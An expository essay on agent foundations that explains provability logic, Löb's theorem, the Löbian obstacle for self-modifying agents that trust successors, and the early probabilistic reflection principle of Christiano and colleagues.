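# From proofs to probabilities in agent foundations: which guarantees were lost, which were kept, and how researchers decide to drop a formalism

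## What the proof-based theory was for, and the logic it rests on

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent is any system that forms beliefs and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and it is idealised mostly in that the theory ignores how long its computations take. The field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers did most of the work until 2024. From about 2013 they wrote their theories in provability logic, the logic of what a mathematical system can prove about its own proofs. Over the next few years they moved to probabilistic tools, which changed which guarantees they could prove about an agent.

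*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the history of computer chess to explain why ideal agents are worth studying even though nobody can build one. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows with necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 description of an ideal player, which searches the whole tree of moves and replies, showed what Poe had missed. The full tree is far too big to build, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why any practical chess program should play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally clear statement of the problem that a general reasoning agent has to solve.

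Five jobs recur in this research:

- An agent may have to decide whether to build, or turn itself into, a smarter agent. It can't check in advance everything the successor will do, since an agent able to do that would already be as smart as the successor.
- It has to give probabilities to statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a reasoner who knows exactly how a Rube Goldberg machine works and still can't tell which of two chutes the ball will drop into, because the working-out is too long.
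- It has to choose an action, and so has to ask what would happen if it did something that it won't in fact do. For a deterministic program, this means asking what would follow from a false statement about the program's own output.
- It may meet another program whose source code it can read, and it should then cooperate where that pays, without leaving itself open to exploitation.
- It has to predict agents as powerful as itself, which are at the same time trying to predict it.

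### Why the first researchers wanted proofs

Benja Fallenstein, then at Bristol University and a regular at MIRI's workshops, made the case for proofs in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. The interview discusses a model of an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. Fallenstein called this a toy model and said that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities about most things. Fallenstein's argument for proofs was about the special case of an AI rewriting its own code.

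Suppose an AI improves itself a billion times in a row, and each rewrite has a chance ε of corrupting its goals. The chance of at least one corruption is then at most a billion times ε. To be 99% sure that the goals survive, it is enough to keep ε below one in 100 billion, the figure Fallenstein gives. At an error rate of one in a million, a billion independent rewrites would produce about a thousand corruptions on average.

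Testing won't establish a probability as low as one in 100 billion. It would take too many trials, but the bigger problem is that the AI needs to know how its descendants will behave once they are far more capable than anything it can run or simulate now. In a formal proof, all the risk is in the axioms, and it doesn't grow with the number of steps because the steps don't fail independently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, made this point in a 2005 mailing-list message that MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints: if the underlying system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

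Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought logic was the wrong tool to start with. He would have used a martingale, a kind of random process that can be arranged so that its failures cluster, which bounds the total chance of failure over a very long run even when every step involves some chance. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein accepted this as a more flexible way of distributing the same total allowance for error, but replied that most rewrites would still need extreme confidence, and that this confidence needs a source. That seems right, and it explains why experiments can't supply the confidence, but it doesn't show that proofs can, because nobody knew how to write "this design will keep its goals" as a mathematical sentence.

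MIRI conceded the gap two months later, with an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his new encryption system only by factoring a large number, which everyone assumes is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text the attacker chose. Rabin's theorem was correct, but its assumptions left out this kind of attack. MIRI expected a worse version of this problem with AI, because a formal definition of good behaviour is much harder to get right than a definition of secrecy. Fallenstein added that a proof about a program describes an ideal computer, but a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a real one, so researchers would still need probabilities to account for hardware errors.

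A second, more speculative reason for starting with proofs was that Fallenstein expected the known limits on self-reference in logic to reappear in some form for agents that reason with probabilities, so lessons from proof-seeking agents would carry over. When a reviewer for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote that, in MIRI's view, robust reasoning will resemble logical reasoning, the reply was that the systems in question needn't resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the obstacles did carry over to early probabilistic logics. But in *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the central obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Understanding that obstacle, and why probability might or might not remove it, requires some logic.

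### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system has a language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The language determines which strings of symbols count as sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A theorem is the last line of a proof. A computer can check a proof without interpreting its sentences.

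Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, "plus one", addition, multiplication and equality, along with the usual logical vocabulary. Its axioms describe how these operations work and include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves the sentence φ.

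Such a system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, which logicians write as ⊥. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound. Yudkowsky (2020), in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, attributes this belief to experience, since PA's theorems have always turned out true so far. One could also argue that PA's axioms are evidently true of the numbers and that its rules never lead from truth to falsehood.

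The sentences of PA are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use them to express statements about proofs. He assigned a code number to every sentence and every proof. "The proof with number p proves the sentence with number x" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which a machine can check by calculation and PA can express. So "some number codes a PA proof of φ" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ and read "box φ".

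Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □φ from PA ⊢ φ, which are easy to confuse. PA ⊢ φ is a claim about PA, made from outside it. □φ is a sentence in PA's own language that can appear in a PA proof and that PA may or may not prove.

The difference shows in the sentence □φ → φ, "if PA proves φ, then φ". Anyone who believes that PA is sound accepts this for every φ. When φ is ⊥, the sentence is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "PA does not prove a contradiction", which expresses PA's consistency in PA's own language. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that PA does not prove this sentence if PA is consistent. The same holds for any consistent system whose axioms a computer can list and which contains enough arithmetic to do the coding. So anyone who trusts PA accepts at least one instance of □φ → φ that PA can't prove. Löb's theorem identifies the others by showing that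 PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ itself.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability: is it provable or not? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb answered three years later with a much more general result:

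If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it proves φ. Henkin's sentence H is therefore provable, because H is constructed so that PA proves □H → H.

The proof needs three facts about the box, which logicians know as the derivability conditions:

- (D1) If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. When a proof exists, PA can verify that it does.
- (D2) PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA knows that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
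- (D3) PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is D1 again, this time as something PA itself proves.

Löb's proof also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that PA can express, the lemma gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to the claim that S has the property. If the property is "is not provable", S is Gödel's sentence. Löb's proof uses the property "if it is provable, then φ".

Assume, then, that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

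1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ with PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. Take the left-to-right half, ψ → (□ψ → φ). By D1, PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
3. By D2, PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
4. By D2 once more, PA ⊢ □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ). Chaining this to step 3 gives PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
5. By D3, PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. With step 4, this gives PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
6. Here the assumption comes in. Since PA ⊢ □φ → φ, step 5 gives PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
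7. But □ψ → φ is the right-hand side of step 1, so PA ⊢ ψ.
8. By D1, PA ⊢ □ψ.
9. Steps 6 and 8 together give PA ⊢ φ.

Löb's proof has the same structure as an old paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what S states. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof uses provability in place of truth, so it needs a way to get from "φ is provable" to φ. The assumption supplies this at step 6. Without it, the derivation stops at step 5.

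Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent. If PA proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem PA proves ⊥. So a consistent PA does not prove its own consistency.

The box also has a small logic, GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its characteristic axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, is the form of Löb's theorem that PA itself can prove. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about provability using only boxes and the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a computer can decide whether any given formula follows from GL, but no computer can do the same for all of PA. This is much of provability logic's appeal as a tool, because a researcher can often calculate what two programs will do if they act only on what they can prove about each other.

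Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that acts on proofs can't prove in general that what a successor with the same proof system proves will be true. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. But the same theorem also lets two programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will. The best-known program of this kind is FairBot.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test for cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

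| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating. Defecting gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Mutual cooperation isn't one, since either player could switch to defection and go from 2 to 3.

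The argument for defecting treats the other player's choice as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent playing against an exact copy of itself. Both must make the same choice, so they can only get 2 each or 1 each, yet an agent that considers only what its action physically causes will still defect. The argument is also doubtful when the players are programs that can read each other's code, because if one program had chosen differently, the other might have responded differently.

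The proof-based period opened with a draft paper on tiling agents, which approve the construction of successors much like themselves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the draft in June 2013. Modal agents, programs that choose their moves by provability logic, appeared in 2014. Reflective oracles, idealised devices for predicting programs that may consult the same device, date from 2015. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences, followed in 2016. MIRI's agent foundations team ended in 2024. In 2025 Demski and colleagues sketched new tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues, whose work Levine describes, used the proof assistant Lean to check proofs of cooperation.

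## Trusting a successor by proof

The October 2013 draft on tiling agents by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describes an agent with a goal, G, and a single rule. The agent takes an action b only if its formal system T proves b → G, "if I do b, I achieve the goal". If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat as harmless. One of its possible actions is to build a successor that follows the same kind of rule. They asked which successors the parent can approve under its own rule.

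Yudkowsky and Herreshoff held that an agent should be able to approve a smarter successor without knowing which actions the successor will take. This is the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In the model, the parent may prove statements about all the successor's possible actions at once, but it can't rely on working out which one the successor will take and checking the result. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a survey of this work by Fallenstein and Soares, *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, which pointed out that the usual theory of expected utility violates the principle. To compute the value of acting now, an ideal maximiser needs to know what it will do in every later situation, so it has to make all its later decisions before its first one. Fallenstein and Soares thought proof-based agents were the best available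 model of an agent that leaves its later decisions open.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the successor has the same goal as the parent and uses the same system T. The parent would reason as follows.

1. The successor's code makes it act only on proofs. So T proves, for every action b: if the successor does b, then □(b → G).
2. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove, for every b: if the successor does b, then the successor achieves G.
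3. Getting from the first statement to the second takes □(b → G) → (b → G), for every b that the successor might choose. With it, the successor's proof gives b → G, and since the successor does b, G follows.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(b → G) → (b → G) only if T already proves b → G.

So the parent can approve the successor by this argument only if T already proves that every action available to the successor achieves the goal, including the ones the successor would reject. If any of those actions would fail, approval requires T to prove something false. To approve its equals regardless of the goal and the available actions, an agent would need T to prove □φ → φ for every φ, which no consistent T can do.

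The designers believe that T is sound, so they can see that the successor is safe, but the agent can't repeat their argument inside T. *A simple model of the loebstacle* illustrates this with a small game. Each agent in an endless line can continue, quit or explode, and picks its move by searching for PA proofs that a move earns at least a certain utility. Suppose the next agent first looks for a proof that exploding earns high utility. If PA were inconsistent, that proof would exist, so the current agent could rule out an explosion only by proving PA consistent.

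The obstacle remains even when the agent is uncertain about the world. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least the default's. When the suggestion is to become another agent of this kind, the proof must show that the action installs the new code, that the new default is at least as good as the old one, and that whatever the new agent's system proves about expected utility is true. The first two are facts about the environment, which the agent may well be able to prove, but the third again requires it to prove □φ → φ.

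Fallenstein and Soares found the same problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself whenever it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine also has trouble comparing a rewrite with its default, which is to continue unchanged. It can't prove that its current proof checker is consistent, and an inconsistent checker would accept any proposal, possibly including the best one. The machine therefore can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

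### Successors with ever weaker systems

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Define T₂ from T₁, and T₃ from T₂, in the same way.

An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. Step 3 needs "if T₂ proves b → G, then b → G", which is an axiom of T₃, and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid it because the two systems differ. The T₂ agent can approve a T₁ agent in the same way. The T₃ agent doesn't have to check this second approval, since building a successor is another action that the T₂ agent takes only with a proof. The T₁ agent can then approve one that uses PA. But PA has no axioms about its own soundness or any other system's, so the third successor can't use this argument to approve a fourth. Fallenstein and Soares started from T₇ and got seven rewrites.

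A larger starting index only delays the end of the chain of successors. The index can even be infinite if agents use ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. But each successor must still have a smaller index than the agent before it, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule, and every strategy eventually kills it. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once. In the version Fallenstein and Soares use, T₁'s added axioms allow the step from "PA proves this for every height" to "this holds for every height", so T₁ proves the general statement. When an agent using T₁ hands over to a successor using PA, the successor therefore can't prove something the agent could.

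### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

The indices could instead go up, with each Tₙ containing the axioms "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". This definition is circular because every system refers to the next, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits it. However, these theories are inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove that this always works. T₀ therefore proves that whatever it proves is true, so by Löb's theorem it proves every statement.

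Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the sequence by adding a condition ψ(n), which states that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The axioms of Tₙ become "if ψ(n), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". For any particular n, PA can prove ψ(n) by calculation, so each system proves the next one sound. But PA can't prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, so PA can no longer raise all the indices. Researchers call this construction Marcello's waterfall.

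The waterfall's theories are consistent but unsound. For example, T₀ proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC. This unsoundness can cause an agent that uses such a theory to fail completely at a simple task.

An agent might want to press a button and not care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons: "If I wait, then at the next moment I'll either press the button or have a proof that I'll press it later. Anything I prove is true, so I'll press the button eventually in either case. I can therefore wait." It waits. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

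In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, each version of the agent relies on a later version to press the button, and no version ever does. If there were a last moment, the agent would have to press the button then, and the earlier versions would be right to rely on that. The argument needs only enough trust in the next version's proofs, so it applies even when the versions use different formal systems, and an agent built on the waterfall never presses the button.

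An agent that uses ZFC throughout presses the button immediately, because it can't prove that its next version's proofs are true and so can't prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares describe this limitation, the Löbian obstacle, as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the obstacle therefore can't let an agent trust its successors' proofs about everything, because such an agent would put off pressing the button forever.

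Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, written at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, described a chain that refuses the right part. Fallenstein and Paul Christiano kept the condition ψ(n) but weakened what follows from it:

Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

Each system now proves only that the next one is consistent, which is weaker than soundness but enough to trust the next system's proofs of Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence has the form "for every number x, P(x)", where a computer can check P(x) for any given x. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves a false Π₁ sentence. Then some x is a counterexample, which PA can verify by calculation. Tₙ₊₁ includes PA, so it would prove both the sentence and its negation and would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that every Π₁ sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true.

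An agent can approve a successor if the goal is a Π₁ sentence, meaning one that a finite check could refute if it were false. "Do not destroy the world" qualifies, provided a computer could in principle check, for each time t, whether the world still exists at t. "Press the button at some time" does not, because no finite check could refute it. The agent cannot rely on its successor's proof that the successor will press the button later, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to expected utility. If the utilities are computable fractions and later ones count for less, so that the total stays finite, "this action is at least as good as the default" can be written as a Π₁ sentence.

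The consistency of these theories needs an argument. Suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves all of these systems consistent, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Now suppose instead that T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC would prove this and therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Hence if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later systems are then also consistent, so every added axiom is true and every Tₙ is sound.

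Each theory in the chain is slightly weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and a little more. But Fallenstein pointed out that the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a system's strength, can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the successors are equally strong by that measure.

### One system for every generation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second workaround, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. They added a symbol κ to the language for a natural number about which the system has no information. They also added an axiom for every φ, stating that if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

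An agent that acts only if T_κ proves that nothing bad will happen for the next κ steps can approve building a copy of itself that will act one step later under the same rule. If κ > 0, the copy's proof and the new axiom show that nothing bad will happen for κ − 1 steps after the copy acts. The parent has to check the present step itself, which brings the total to κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

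The theorems of T_κ hold for every value of κ, which can be shown by induction from outside the theory. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition fails. If the theorems hold when κ is n, then the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems. A proof that nothing bad happens for κ steps therefore shows that nothing bad happens for any number of steps. T_κ also can't prove that waiting to press the button is good enough, because "I press the button within κ steps" is false when κ is 0 unless the agent presses it now.

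The drawback is that κ doesn't correspond to anything in the agent's world. It's hard to say what an agent would believe if it believed T_κ. The goal must also be in a form that can safely lose a step at every approval.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a later version, model polymorphism, in working software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL, or higher-order logic, is the logic of several proof assistants, programs that check proofs line by line. In the proof assistant HOL4, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented "if φ is provable, then φ" by assuming that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set so big that ZFC can't prove there is one. This assumption let them build a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, and their program produces a proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. Löb's theorem allows this because the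 logic they reason in includes the large cardinal assumption and the logic they reason about does not. To get model polymorphism, they assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Both assumptions are much stronger than PA.

### Successors that are no worse than their parent

In all these workarounds, the parent has to prove that the successor's actions are good. It could instead require a proof that the successor is no worse than the parent. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows the difference with a toy model. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor that those accept says yes to chocolate, and so on. X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence.

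It's easy to write a winner that rejects all successors, or one that accepts only exact copies of itself. A more useful program would say yes to chocolate, and would accept a successor Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner. This program is also a winner if PA is sound, but it rejects itself. If PA proved that the program is a winner, PA would also prove that it never accepts a program that always says no. PA would then prove that some sentence has no PA proof, which amounts to proving that PA is consistent.

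The obvious repair is for X to accept Y exactly when PA proves the sentence φ, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". A winner accepts only winners, so if X accepts Y, then φ is true. PA therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. This holds for every Y, so X accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate.

The version that works counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Because X says yes, it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps, and then neither can its successors. By induction, X never loses.

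X accepts itself, since no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts a program X′ with different code but the same rule, which can be shown with Löb's theorem. Let φ now be "X′ can't lose in fewer steps than X", and suppose PA proves φ. Whenever X′ accepts a program Z, PA proves that Z is no worse than X′ and therefore no worse than X, so X accepts Z too. Hence φ is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

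Another solution, proposed in reply to the toy model, restricts what the successor may do. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. This is also safe, but the successor can never approve a program that its parent would have rejected. In both versions, X never proves that it will win. Only the designer's argument assumes that PA is sound, which seems the right place for that assumption, though the goal is again never to fail, rather than to eventually do something.

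### Trust in copies, notes and one's own knowledge

By 2015, researchers had ways past both the obstacle and the paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, lists the problems that remained. An agent built on an endless chain trusts its successors but not an exact copy of itself, so it has to keep rewriting itself to stay trustworthy. An agent with a strict safety requirement and no way to modify itself might even prefer to destroy itself. Model polymorphism removes this problem, though Yudkowsky objected that an agent using it trusts its later self only because time will have passed.

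An agent can find it as hard to trust its past self as to trust a successor. Suppose it proves a difficult theorem φ, writes it in a notebook, and reads the entry a week later. Because it writes down only what it has proved, it can infer □φ, but it can't infer φ itself. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed an agent that acts on □φ or □□φ just as it would on φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the Löbian obstacle.

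A third problem is that model polymorphism does not let an agent imitate a copy of itself that it has seen make the same hard decision. Because the copy acts only on proofs, imitating it would save time. One commenter thought the agent should not be allowed to imitate. Otherwise, if someone told the agent what it was about to do, it could conclude that the action must be safe and do it for that reason. The summary therefore requires that the copy reached its decision without imitating anyone.

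One might try to avoid Löb's theorem by dropping one of the few premises in its proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of belief and knowledge, where the box means "the agent believes" or "the agent knows". The standard logics include positive introspection (condition D3), which says that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. Ahrenbach drops this condition and requires only that an agent that believes φ considers it possible that it knows φ, so Löb's theorem no longer follows.

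This doesn't help a proof-based agent, because PA provability satisfies D3. The knowledge half of the proposal also leads to a contradiction. Ahrenbach keeps the rules that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem, and wants the agent to be able to reason about self-referential sentences. Take a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "the agent doesn't know S". If the agent knew S, S would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Hence the agent doesn't know S, which proves S. But then S is a theorem, so the agent knows it. This argument, called the knower paradox, doesn't use positive introspection. The belief half of Ahrenbach's logic escapes it, but the knowledge half needs a further restriction.

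*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) returns to proofs for programs that modify themselves. An untrusted source, such as a language model, proposes a change along with a proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. In the paper's example, the program is a tower of interpreters, each running the one below, and a change must leave existing behaviour intact. The checker admits a rule that makes (2 3 4), previously meaningless, evaluate to 24, and rejects one that would double every numerical result. The checker never has to prove its own soundness because people outside the system vouch for it.

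### The strongest guarantee

Logicians have since worked out how much each theory in an endless chain can prove about the next. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the theorem that there is an endless computable chain of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent, as in Fallenstein's chain. The theories in such a chain can also each prove the next 1-consistent, a stronger property that covers sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". 2-consistency is stronger still and covers sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z". Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no sequence of 2-consistent theories that a computer can list has each theory proving the next 2-consistent. Sound theories are 2-consistent, so no such sequence of sound theories can have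 each theory prove the next one sound without restriction.

Albert Visser constructed a chain with unrestricted trust, but its theories prove false sentences of the form "there is a number with this checkable property". The waterfall has the same defect. "I will press the button at some time" can have this form.

The proof-based theory's strongest guarantee rests on three assumptions: ZFC is consistent, the agents describe their environment correctly, and the goal is a Π₁ sentence, one that a finite check would expose if it were false. Under these assumptions, there is a computable sequence of sound systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, such that an agent using Tₙ can approve a successor using Tₙ₊₁ without knowing what the successor will do. The line of successors has no end, and no action that any of them takes based on a proof violates the goal. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the agents may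 search for proofs, and it doesn't cover goals that require something to be done eventually.

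## The first probabilistic repair: a system that can almost describe its own beliefs

The proof-based guarantee needed an endless sequence of different systems because no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true. In March 2013, three months before the draft on tiling agents, MIRI released a result that suggested another way around this limit. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, describes a single system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, which it gets almost exactly right.

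### Why a language can't define its own truth

An agent that trusts its successor would like to say that everything the successor concludes is true. To say this in one sentence, the agent needs a predicate True in its language. For True to mean truth, the agent's system should prove True('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence φ, where 'φ' is the code number of φ. Alfred Tarski showed in 1933 that no consistent system with enough arithmetic to do the coding has such a predicate in its own language.

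The proof uses the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence L, the liar, with L ↔ ¬True('L'). The requirement on the predicate gives True('L') ↔ L. Together they give True('L') ↔ ¬True('L'), a contradiction. The box of provability logic avoids this because it expresses provability, and PA doesn't prove □φ ↔ φ for every φ.

Tarski concluded that truth for one language has to be defined in a stronger one. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, but defining truth for set theory takes an even stronger language. This hierarchy resembles the line of successors in which each uses a weaker system than the last. Other logicians gave sentences like the liar a third value, "undefined". According to the paper's introduction, quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), languages with this third value have no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many properties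 that matter for self-reference become undefined along with the paradoxes.

### The reflection principle

Christiano and colleagues used probabilities instead. They started with a theory T, such as ZFC, and a function P that assigns every sentence a number between 0 and 1. They called P coherent if models can be weighted so that P(φ) is always the total weight of the models in which φ is true. A model is an interpretation of the language that makes every sentence either true or false. A coherent P therefore gives logical truths probability 1 and equivalent sentences the same probability, and it satisfies P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

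These rules are also sufficient. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains how to recover a weighting from any P that obeys them. The procedure goes through all the sentences in order. Whenever the sentences accepted so far leave the next one undecided, it accepts that sentence with the probability P gives it conditional on those already accepted, and accepts its negation with the remaining probability. The result is a complete theory that contains φ with probability P(φ).

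Next, they added a symbol for P to the language. P(φ) is the number the function assigns to φ, while P('φ') is an expression that can appear inside a sentence. So far nothing connects the two, so a coherent function could assign probability 1 to φ and also to the sentence "P('φ') = 0".

The obvious connection would be that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

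No coherent P satisfies this principle. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with G ↔ P('G') < 1, so G is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 1. If P(G) is below 1, the left-to-right half of the principle makes the system certain that P('G') < 1. That claim is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of G and therefore certain that P('G') < 1. The right-to-left half of the principle then makes P(G) below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, as they did for the liar sentence.

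Christiano and colleagues kept only the left-to-right half, which is their reflection principle:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The other half mostly still holds. If the system gives any positive probability to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) were outside that range, the system would be certain that it was, and would give the statement probability 0.

### How the system avoids the paradox

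The first half of the argument about G still works, so P(G) = 1, but the second half now fails. Since P(G) is 1, the reflection principle makes the system certain that P('G') lies between 0.99 and 1.01, between 0.9999 and 1.0001, and so on. Each interval includes numbers below 1, so the system can be certain that P('G') is below 1 and also that it is above any given fraction less than 1.

In the models that make all this true, P('G') is less than 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive fraction. This is consistent, but it means the system is certain of something false about itself, because P(G) is exactly 1. The paradox would return with closed intervals, which include their endpoints. P(G) lies in the closed interval from 1 to 1, so the system would have to be certain that P('G') is exactly 1. G would then have probability 0, contradicting P(G) = 1.

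Other thresholds work the same way. If G′ is the sentence "my probability is below 0.3", the only possible value is P(G′) = 0.3. With any lower value the system would be certain of G′, and with any higher value it would be certain that G′ is false. So the system assigns a 30% chance to its probability for G′ being very slightly below 0.3, and a 70% chance to it being 0.3 or very slightly above. Logical inductors later reached the same answer in the limit by a computable method.

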